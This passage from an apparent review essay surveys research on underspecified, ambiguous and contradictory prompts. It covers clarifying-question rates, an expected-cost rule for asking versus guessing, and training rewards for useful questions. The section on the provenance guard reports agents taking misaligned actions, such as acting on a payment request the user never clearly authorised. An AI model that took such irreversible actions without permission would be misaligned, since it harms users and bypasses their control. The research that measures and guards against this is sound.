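COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian optimiser gained 3.8. The average of the two is the 4.8% that the paper reports as its overall improvement. Travel advice improved by less than one point with either method. The Bayesian result is the best evidence against stating every requirement, because that optimiser removed about half of them and the outputs still met slightly more of the full list. The prompts were also more than 40% shorter.

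COPRO-R's advantage over ordinary COPRO may come mostly from its larger budget, since checking every requirement is expensive. When Yang and colleagues let COPRO spend the same amount of money on the code explanation task, by trying 60 prompts instead of nine, it scored only 0.2 points lower, though it took 2.8 times as long.

Both new optimisers also need a list of requirements and a way to check each one. They can determine whether a prompt should mention visas only if someone has already put visas on the list. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a full list outside the prompt and testing every requirement whenever the prompt or the model changes, including those the model currently meets by default.

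Guides for newer models also advise against exhaustive prompts. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instructions developed for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can lower output quality. It adds that one short request for brevity works as well as a list of habits to avoid. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the result and letting the model choose how to reach it. This advice is mostly about instructions on how to work, and it doesn't mean that a model can guess a word limit or a travel date. Developers who delete old instructions should test the prompt without them.

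A reason can sometimes replace several instructions. Anthropic's general guide contrasts "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech program will read the response aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A model given the explanation can work out that it should also avoid other symbols the program can't pronounce.

Even correct detail can do harm. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a familiar technical term led models to a memorised but wrong solution, and vaguer wording fixed the error. Such cases are exceptions. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that missing information caused large losses that were hard to recover without drawing on what the user knew. Its method produces guidelines on what users should include for a given type of task, and following them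 improved performance by an average of 15% to 82%, depending on the benchmark.

### UNDERSPEC-DR: incomplete questions to research agents

Guidelines help users who have the missing information but didn't think to include it. People researching an unfamiliar subject may not know the technical terms or which details matter. They are also the natural users of deep research agents, which search the web over many steps, read what they find and write a long report with citations.

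Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at what such users leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to an agent called DR Tulu. If an answer wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the question and tried again until they were satisfied. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query contained information that the first had lacked:

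- **Scope**, such as a period, place or population, was missing from 45% of the 176 first queries.
- **Terminology**, meaning the exact technical term or name, was missing from 37%.
- **Preferences**, such as criteria for a comparison or a format for the answer, were missing from 33%.

About a fifth of the first queries lacked more than one of these. The pairs cover only questions that the researchers had to rewrite, so they show what failed queries lacked but can't be used to estimate how often queries fail. The sample is also small, with three people from technical fields.

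Wen and colleagues then built UNDERSPEC-DR, a test that compares complete and incomplete versions of the same question. They took complete questions from three existing benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 mini delete the scope, replace technical terms with generic words, delete the preferences, or do all three. Two team members checked the rewrites and corrected some. To see whether the rewrites looked natural, the team applied the same procedure to the junior researchers' final queries and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the rewritten queries from the real first queries. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

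Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi-DR, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded each answer against a rubric, for example a list of points that a good answer should cover. The rubric always belonged to the complete question, even when the agent had seen only the incomplete one. If *S*(*a*; *q*) is the score of answer *a* for the complete question *q*, and *q*′ is the incomplete version, the effect of the omission is the average of

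*S*(answer to *q*′; *q*) − *S*(answer to *q*; *q*).

The scores for ResearchQA, the largest of the benchmarks, run from 0 to 1:

| Agent | Complete | No preferences | No scope | No exact terms | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.791 | 0.694 | 0.615 | 0.565 | 0.294 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.496 | 0.466 | 0.449 | 0.215 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.840 | 0.763 | 0.681 | 0.624 | 0.334 |

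Not every question contained all three kinds of detail, so the columns cover partly different questions. With all the details removed, the agents lost between 60% and 65% of their scores on ResearchQA, and between 26% and 53% on the other two benchmarks. Removing only one kind of detail lowered scores less, and on ScholarQA-Bench most of these losses were too small to distinguish from chance.

Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the most extreme rewrites were meant to remove all the important details, and a human librarian could not have recovered them either. The scores therefore reflect the harm to the user from missing details more than poor reasoning by the agents.

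### A sound answer to another question

One ResearchQA question is about the advantages and risks of using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that patients inhale as a mist, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's answer to the complete question scored 0.83 and covered how the drug controls bleeding in the throat, whether it spares patients a second operation, how to care for children, and when to operate.

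GPT-5.4 mini created the incomplete version by removing the reference to the operation. DR Tulu then wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and partly about nosebleeds and sinus procedures. It emphasised that the inhaled drug stopped bleeding within 30 minutes more often than the intravenous form in emergency patients who were coughing up blood. The score fell to 0.42. A surgeon could check the report's references and find that they support it, but still learn little about patients who have just had their tonsils out.

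The citation figures suggest that this is a general pattern. Wen and colleagues measured the share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them, for two agents on two benchmarks. When questions lacked all three kinds of detail, DR Tulu's share went from 50.5% to 50.9% and GPT-5.4's from 70.9% to 68.8%, and neither change was statistically significant. Checking a report's sources therefore won't reveal that it answers the wrong question.

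Not every omission has this effect. Another question asked how methotrexate works in "moderate-to-severe" atopic dermatitis, a form of eczema. With the severity removed, DR Tulu still discussed moderate and severe cases, and it got full marks on both versions. But in a question about how temperature affects the nets that the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans* uses to trap prey, replacing the name with "a fungus" cut the score from 0.75 to 0.25. The rest of the question did not identify the species, so the agent wrote about several kinds of fungus.

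### Whether the agents noticed

Wen and colleagues sorted the responses by what the agent did about the missing information. An agent could ask the user, state an assumption and continue, or answer with no sign of having noticed a gap. These are the shares for ResearchQA questions that lacked all three kinds of detail:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
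| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

When only the scope was missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of cases and the other two agents never did. On DeepResearch Bench, the agents stated assumptions more often, and DR Tulu did so in about half of its responses. Wen and colleagues classified only the responses to incomplete questions, so the agents may also state assumptions when a question is complete.

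In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more points than answers in which the agent noticed nothing missing. The stated assumptions may not have caused the difference. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents recognise mainly the most serious gaps, where any guess is likely to be wrong. Stating an assumption also has a benefit that the rubric doesn't measure, because a surgeon who meant something else can read "assuming you mean bleeding in the lungs" and know at once to rephrase the question.

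The searches changed too. To measure how far an agent had strayed, Wen and colleagues converted its first and last search queries into vectors **v**₁ and **v**ₘ, which represent their meanings as lists of numbers, and calculated

drift = 1 − cos(**v**₁, **v**ₘ).

The result is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as the queries diverge. Drift increased significantly for all three agents when all three kinds of detail were missing. The agents jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but did not use more of those documents' vocabulary in their next queries.

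When the question left out details, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from it, and more came from none of the question, earlier searches or documents. Wen and colleagues interpret these extra words as the agent filling the gap from what it learned in training. Some of the shift is automatic, because a shorter question has fewer words to reuse. Still, they suggest that a high share of such words could be a sign that the user has left something out. An agent that detected the gap this way would still have to work out whether more searching could fill it, because searching can't reveal some details, such as which operation the surgeon had in mind.

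## Ambiguous requests, and when a model should ask

Research agents seldom ask about missing details, and most models seldom ask about ambiguous wording. For example, "Who played Annie?" has several right answers because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. To handle this well, a model has to notice the ambiguity, then either ask which film the user means or state which one its answer assumes. If it asks, it has to ask a question the user can answer and then use the reply.

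A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may notice that the question could refer to any of the three films but name only the actress from the 1982 one. A user who meant the 2014 film then gets the wrong name and no warning.

### What models notice and what they do about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared whether models notice ambiguity with whether they disclose it. It used AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset of questions that people had typed into a search engine. AmbigQA's creators found that more than half of such questions had several plausible answers, and rewrote each ambiguous question as a set of clear ones. Su and Cardie's sample of 1,000 contained 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones.

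The study tested ten older models: six from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Qwen2.5 models. In one test, the models responded to the questions, and a judge model recorded whether each response contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In another, the models read a definition of ambiguity and labelled each question ambiguous or unambiguous.

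Eight of the ten models labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. But when the models were asked to answer the same questions, seven answered more than 95% of them, and the lowest rate was 85.7%. No model asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of them. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked about: ambiguous questions | Asked about: clear questions |
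|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The results for clear questions weaken the evidence that models recognise it. Qwen2.5-14B called clear and ambiguous questions ambiguous at almost the same rate, so it could hardly tell them apart. On average, the ten models called 62% of ambiguous questions and 49% of clear ones ambiguous. They also objected to 47% of the questions that had been rewritten specifically to remove ambiguity. Some of these objections may be fair, since the people who labelled the data could have missed a possible interpretation. But a model that calls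 most questions ambiguous will get most of the ambiguous ones right even if it can barely distinguish them from clear ones.

The conclusion is better supported for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both labeled ambiguous questions as ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than they did clear ones, yet they rarely asked the user anything. This may be partly because Su and Cardie asked the models to answer directly, an instruction that someone typing a question into a chatbot doesn't give.

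A model can also ask a useless question if it recognizes that a request is ambiguous but misidentifies why. When models correctly called a question ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to shared names (such as two people called Ben Stone) more often than people did. People more often pointed to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle.

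Many applications search for relevant documents and give them to the model along with the question. Su and Cardie tested this by adding Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for it on 4.9% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 2.4% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

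Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, which makes them more likely to call it clear. On average, though, the passages made the models somewhat better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, but less likely to mention ambiguity. The share of clear questions they called ambiguous fell from 49% to 38%, while the share of ambiguous questions they labeled correctly fell only from 62% to 59%.

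Newer models may ask clarifying questions more often. The research agent built on GPT-5.4 sometimes asked them when a question lacked several details, though it usually went ahead without doing so.

### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

A model that asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome. Someone who wants to know who played Annie would probably prefer a list of three actresses to a clarifying question. Whether a model should ask depends on how likely it is to guess right, how much harm a wrong guess does and how much trouble a question causes.

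Suppose the model's best guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the user *L* and a question costs *q*. The expected cost of guessing is (1 − *p*) × *L*, so the model should ask when

*q* < (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Equivalently, the model should ask when *p* is below 1 − *q*/*L*. The quantities *q* and *L* can be in any shared unit, such as minutes of the user's time. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

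A user asks a chatbot to summarise a report's findings on "men and women over 60", and the chatbot estimates an 80% chance that the age limit covers both groups. If it guesses that reading and is wrong, the user loses two minutes reading the summary and asking again. Answering a clarifying question would take the user half a minute. Guessing loses the user an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes, less than a question would take, so the chatbot should guess.

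*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes an agent whose user tells it to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or just telling the user about it. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the user wants to pay, that getting the money back would take an hour, and that asking would take two minutes because the user has to return to the screen. Guessing would lose an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes, so the agent should ask. Although it is more confident than the chatbot, it would need to be about 97% sure before guessing became the better choice, compared with 75% for the chatbot.

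A model can also state its assumption and proceed. If reading the assumption costs *s*, and seeing it lowers the cost of a wrong guess to *L*′, the expected cost is

*s* + (1 − *p*) × *L*′.

For the summary, a note such as "I've taken 'over 60' to apply to both groups" takes about three seconds (0.05 minutes) to read. A user who meant something else can stop there, which might halve the loss to one minute. The expected loss is then 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25 minutes, less than for either guessing silently or asking. For the payment, such a note barely helps, because the user reads it after the money has gone. If the agent states its assumption before paying and waits for approval, it is in effect asking a question.

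People seem to make a similar trade-off. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations from a game in which one player described a structure of coloured blocks and another built it. Builders rarely asked what an ambiguous "that" or "the previous one" referred to. Instead, they placed some blocks and then asked "like that?". Most conversations contained clarifying questions, but these were typically about the task as a whole, such as whether to repeat a pattern. A misplaced block is easy to fix, whereas misunderstanding a pattern can waste many moves.

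The human builders sometimes guessed when asking a question would have saved work. One was told to do "the same thing on the other side", built the wrong thing and had to revise it extensively. A language model given the conversation up to that point asked whether to mirror the blocks. In general, the models asked more questions than people did about ambiguous references and fewer about the task.

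### Where the calculation can go wrong

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. Models' stated confidence was almost useless for predicting failures on IFEval++, and there is little reason to trust it more here. Suppose the agent in the payment example guesses right 80% of the time but puts the figure at 99%. It will calculate an expected loss of 0.6 minutes from guessing, when the true figure is 12 minutes, and pay without asking.

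It also assumes that the user can answer. If a question gets a useful reply with probability *a*, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, asking costs *q* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*) × *L*. The rule becomes

*q* < *a* × (1 − *p*) × *L*.

With *a* = 0.5, the right-hand side in the payment example falls from 3 minutes to 1.5, so a two-minute question is no longer worthwhile. Instead of asking or paying, the agent could leave the request alone, which may be the best option if nothing is due that day.

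A wrong guess can also do more harm at some points in a task than at others. Looking up pending payments does no harm, and it may show what the user meant or at least help the agent ask a better question. An agent can therefore often put off asking until it is about to do something it can't undo.

She and her colleagues built a guard that runs before each tool call. It checks whether the tool suits the task, whether every value (such as the amount or the recipient) can be traced to the conversation, and whether the request has only one reasonable reading. If a check fails, the guard can block the action and ask the user.

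Compared with a judge model that only decided whether an action seemed acceptable, the guard cut the error rate on misaligned actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, of office tasks, the rate fell only from 32.4% to 18.7%. The guard also intervened in 13.0% of the office tasks that the agent completed successfully, compared with 31.2% for the judge. Such interruptions are a drawback of asking, and users who see too many may start approving everything without reading it.

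### How much questions help coding agents

Software tasks are useful for measuring how much asking questions helps, because automatic tests can check whether the code works. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, all detailed enough for a programmer to act on. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each report as a vaguer summary, which often left out code snippets and error messages.

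Coding agents based on six models worked on the tasks in three settings:

- **Full:** the agent got the original report.
- **Hidden:** it got only the summary and could not ask anything.
- **Interaction:** it got the summary and had to put questions to a simulated user. GPT-4o played this user with the full report in front of it, and replied "I don't have that information" if the report didn't contain the answer.

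Every model solved significantly more tasks with interaction than without it. The largest gain was 74% relative to the success rate in the hidden setting. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-v2 reached 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

These gains depended on a prompt that required the models to interact. Without that instruction, the models proceeded on most of the vague reports and asked no questions. In a separate test of whether they could tell vague reports from complete ones, only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. The 74% therefore measures how well agents fill in missing information when required to ask. An agent that has to notice for itself that something is missing would gain less.

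Models also don't always use the answers they get. The simulated user knew which files needed changing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% of the tasks on which it obtained this information and 37.9% of the others. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse with the information, solving 52.4% of tasks compared with 55.4% without it. It searched the code for the files even after the user had told it where they were, apparently following a fixed routine. For both models, the tasks with and without the information were different, so the information may not explain all of the difference in results.

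The experiment probably overstates how much asking questions would help in practice. Real vague reports tend to contain more technical detail than GPT-4o's summaries, which leaves less to gain from asking. The simulated user also answered every question immediately and without complaint, while real users may be away or lose patience after a few questions.

### Asking for what the user knows

A long list of questions makes more work for the user. In a follow-up study, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) examined which questions are worth asking. They had GPT-5 remove selected kinds of information from the same 500 reports, then gave 700 of the altered versions to one coding agent. Its success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

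They then used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed to success. The method averages the effect of adding one kind of information to every combination of the others. Details of the error, such as the exact message, contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. A description of the expected behaviour contributed less. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this order is only a rough guide.

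Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig also argue that the details users omit most often aren't the ones that matter most. This is less certain, because the paper's text and table disagree. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of vague reports and error details from 33%, but the table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, the details that matter most are also the ones omitted most often.

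A question about something important is still useless if the user doesn't know the answer. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the vague one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see, such as "What URL appears in the error message?". Unanswerable ones were often about the software's inner workings, such as the state of a cache. After a certain point, more questions stopped improving the results and sometimes made them worse, because they filled the agent's context with irrelevant material.

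The researchers used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes clarifying questions. Its training rewarded questions that targeted important information and that the user could answer. It also encouraged variety and discouraged repetition. The coding agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with CLARITI's questions, matching its success rate with GPT-5's questions. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, while GPT-5 asked 5.1.

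A small specialised model can thus ask users about 40% fewer questions without losing accuracy, at least in software. However, GPT-5 wrote the vague reports, judged which questions were answerable and simulated the user who answered them. Some of CLARITI's advantage could come from learning what GPT-5 labels as answerable, and real users may know more or less than their reports contain.

### Rewarding a model for useful questions

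CLARITI chooses what to ask, but a separate mechanism has to decide whether to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a single model to do both, using a reinforcement learning method called CIGAsk. In one of their examples, a financial table has figures for 2018 and 2019, and a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" without giving a year. During training, each attempt at a question earns a reward for the accuracy of the final answer, plus two other rewards.

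The first extra reward, counterfactual information gain, measures how much a clarifying question helped:

1. The model asks, "Which year do you mean?", and a simulated user who knows the intended meaning replies "2019".
2. A separate reference model, whose parameters stay frozen throughout training, calculates the probability of the correct answer given the whole conversation.
3. The reference model repeats the calculation with the user's reply deleted.
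4. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities gives the information gain:

IG = log *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, which gives the question a reward of about 0.42. A vague question such as "Can you tell me more?" gets almost no reward if the reply doesn't mention the year. The reference model has to stay frozen because, if it changed along with the model in training, it could start to reward different questions for no good reason.

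The information gain reward trains the model to ask good clarifying questions, but it gives no signal when the model doesn't ask. The second extra reward, the asymmetric ambiguity bonus, provides a signal in those cases by using labels in the training data that mark each question as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

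Giving the model zero bonus for not asking about a clear question encourages it to ask when it is unsure. Suppose the model assigns probability *b* to a question being ambiguous. Asking then earns an expected bonus of 0.3*b* − 0.3(1 − *b*), and not asking earns −0.3*b*, so asking is better when *b* is above one third. If the model also earned +0.3 for not asking about a clear question, the threshold would be one half.

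Li and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The table compares the trained 7-billion-parameter version with other ways of using the same model on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one.

| Method | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous questions | Asked, clear questions |
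|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose between asking and answering | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask for clarification, it asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones. Fine-tuning on conversations that included clarifying questions improved its answers, but it still never asked. It learned to ask selectively only once asking earned a reward. This fits Su and Cardie's suggestion, which they did not test, that models don't point out ambiguity because ordinary training rewards answers that seem helpful. When Li and colleagues removed the ambiguity bonus, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous questions. Without information gain, its answers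 after a clarification got worse.

Only 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, and the model also asks for clarification on 26% of the clear ones. In a typical batch of 100, it would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous questions and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three in five of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. That may be acceptable when answering one takes the user a few seconds. The method also needs training data with known correct answers and ambiguity labels, which don't exist for most of the things people ask chatbots to write.

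### Information gain for agents

An agent's user has a goal rather than a single correct answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, adapted the idea to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. In theory, the best question is the one with the highest expected information gain:

expected gain = *H*(goal) − average of *H*(goal | reply).

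*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the average runs over the replies the user might give. If four goals are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. A question that narrows them down to two gains 1 bit, and one that identifies the goal gains 2 bits. A real conversation has too many possible goals and replies to calculate this average gain. Deng and colleagues instead rewarded each question for how much the actual reply raised the model's own estimate of the probability of the customer's true goal.

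They used this reward to train a small clarifier that works alongside the agent. After each tool call, the clarifier decides whether the result shows that something is missing and, if so, asks the customer a question. The simulated customer had to withhold details unless asked a specific, relevant question, because otherwise the clarifier could earn the reward with generic questions.

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised success rates by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. One comparison shows why the choice of reward matters:

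| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Clarifier interventions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained with a judge's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained with information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Questions that a judge model rated highly did more harm than good. However, the differences are small, and half of each average comes from only 50 airline tasks, so the ranking should be confirmed on more tasks.

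Neither CIGAsk nor this clarifier accounts for how much harm a wrong guess could do. If the two examples above each had two possible meanings, the summary request would have 0.72 bits of ambiguity and the payment request only 0.29, because the agent is already 95% sure. A model that asked wherever it could gain the most information would ask about the summary and pay the bill without asking. CIGAsk's bonus also uses the same threshold of one third whether a mistake would be harmless or disastrous. For agents that can spend money or delete files, training would need to give serious mistakes more weight, or a guard like the one She and colleagues built would have to catch them.

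### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's policy on unclear requests has become more detailed. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec included the default "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This was a guideline, the weakest level of instruction. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) explained that context can override a guideline without an explicit request, and also told models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

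The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a longer discussion of what to do when a request is unclear. According to the summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should cover every reading if it can. It should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It may use what it knows about a user to interpret a request, but not to override the request's details.

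The same document contains an objection to this calculation, which treats a correct guess as harmless. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells models not to treat a prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this principle, an agent that correctly predicts that its user will want to pay a bill still doesn't have the user's permission to pay it. The distinction matters a great deal for an agent with access to a bank account, but hardly matters for a summary, since asking for one gives the model permission to write it.

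Under the new version, models must also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent making the calculation therefore may not lower its estimate of the damage just because it suspects that nothing is at stake. However, OpenAI moved the general principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it.

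Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. It aims to give Claude such a thorough understanding of its situation that Claude could work out suitable rules for itself. Applied to unclear requests, this approach would leave Claude to weigh the likely meaning against the possible harm in each case. That suits decisions about when to ask, because the right choice depends on the particular request. OpenAI's 2025 document argued instead for written defaults, on the grounds that deriving everything from general principles as it goes along is impractical for a model and makes its behaviour less predictable. An application developer may well prefer a model that always asks before making a payment over one that usually judges correctly whether it needs to ask.

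Written policies describe what developers want, but models may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz criticises many of the examples in the new version for having answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. Such examples give a model little help with a request like "handle this", where a sensible assistant might either ask or act.

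## Contradictory instructions in one prompt

A model can fully satisfy an ambiguous request by guessing correctly what the user meant, but any response to a contradictory request will break at least one of the user's demands. The model can only choose which demand to break and whether to tell the user.

### Contradiction and tension

A prompt is contradictory when no output can satisfy all of its constraints. Constraints are merely in tension when meeting one more fully means meeting another less fully, but some outputs still meet both well enough. *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, makes the same distinction. Under its rules, requiring both one sentence and three paragraphs is a conflict, while a tight word limit only makes the task harder.

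"Under 200 words" and "at least 400 words" contradict each other unless they apply to different texts. Other contradictions take arithmetic to find. An email can't have five paragraphs of at least 80 words each and stay within 300 words, because the paragraphs alone would total at least 400.

"Concise" and "complete" are in tension but not contradictory, because neither word sets a limit. A 150-word summary with every main finding could satisfy most readers. A request for all 60 of a report's recommendations, in full and in at most 200 words, would be contradictory. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) excludes constraints that are too vague to have a clear opposite, which rules out most pairs like "concise" and "complete".

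**Two opposed personas** contradict each other only in some tasks. Suppose a prompt tells a model to be an analyst who reports every figure and also a plain speaker who leaves figures out. No summary of a drug trial can satisfy both descriptions, but a birthday greeting can, because it has no figures to report.

Many style constraints are a matter of degree. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses 41 conflicts, some scored yes or no and others on a scale. In the conflict between directness and hedging, a program counts hedging phrases such as "perhaps", and the directness score is 1 minus the hedging score. A response could therefore meet minimums of 0.4 for directness and 0.5 for hedging, but not 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. Users almost never state such thresholds, so it is often unclear whether two adjectives in a prompt contradict each other.

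### How well models detect contradictions

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the main test of contradictory constraints, *ConInstruct*. They wrote 100 instructions for tasks such as emails, stories and reviews, and had GPT-4o add constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that each clashed with an existing one. Two people corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised unclear conflicts, such as an email of 150 to 200 words that "must be brief".

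He and colleagues created contradictory prompts by adding one or more of the new constraints to the end of an instruction. For example, they might add "Use at least ten sentences" to an instruction to write an email of exactly five sentences.

They first asked 18 models only whether a prompt contained conflicting constraints. Each test mixed the 100 conflict-free prompts with up to 100 that had one conflict. The score was

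F1 = 2 × conflicts found / (2 × conflicts found + conflicts missed + false alarms).

DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3%, GPT-4o 84.9% and Qwen2.5-32B 74.1%. Most models with fewer than 7 billion parameters scored below 50%. A program that always answered "yes" would score about 66%, which is higher than the baseline He et al. use, about 49% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score of 67.1% is therefore no evidence that it can detect conflicts.

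F1 combines misses and false alarms, but the scores for the nine types of conflict let us calculate each separately. They imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every conflict in five of the nine types but raised false alarms on 26 of the 100 conflict-free prompts, compared with about 8 for DeepSeek-R1.

Models were worse at detecting conflicts between different kinds of constraint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst when a prompt banned a keyword that was part of a required phrase, for example banning "unforgettable" but requiring the opening "Embark on an unforgettable journey". Its F1 on this type was 60.3%, which means it found fewer than half of these conflicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found all of them.

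Some of the conflicts in *ConInstruct* are not strict contradictions. One example requires a text that suits both laypeople and experts, which a writer could manage by explaining the technical terms. A model that labels such a prompt consistent isn't clearly wrong.

### How often models tell the user

He and colleagues then gave six models the contradictory prompts as ordinary requests. When a prompt had one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned conflicts most often, but still in only 45% of cases, asking the user what to do in 36% and resolving the conflict itself and saying so in 9%.

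Disclosure became more common as the number of conflicts increased. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed a conflict in 32% of responses to prompts with one or two conflicts and in 64% of responses to prompts with five or six. More conflicts give a model more chances to notice one, which could explain the increase without any greater caution. With a single conflict, it disclosed 18% of the time. If it had an independent 18% chance of disclosing each conflict, it would mention at least one in about 66% of prompts with five or six, close to the actual figure.

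GPT-4o classified the responses and agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 400. But 71% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet responses in that sample disclosed a conflict, more than expected from the main results, and He and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also tried a prompt that told models to check for conflicts first, and to ask for clarification instead of answering if they found one:

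| Model | Asked about a conflict, ordinary prompt | Asked about a conflict, told to check | Asked when there was no conflict, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

The extra prompt made models ask about most conflicts, but also about many that didn't exist. If one prompt in ten were contradictory, GPT-4o would question 10 contradictory prompts and 36 consistent ones in every 100, so nearly four in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

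GPT-4o's detection scores imply that it raised false alarms on only about 13 of the same 100 conflict-free prompts when all it had to do was judge them. The detection prompt required an explanation before the verdict, which may have helped. A developer might therefore get fewer false alarms by running the check as a separate step, though He and colleagues did not test this.

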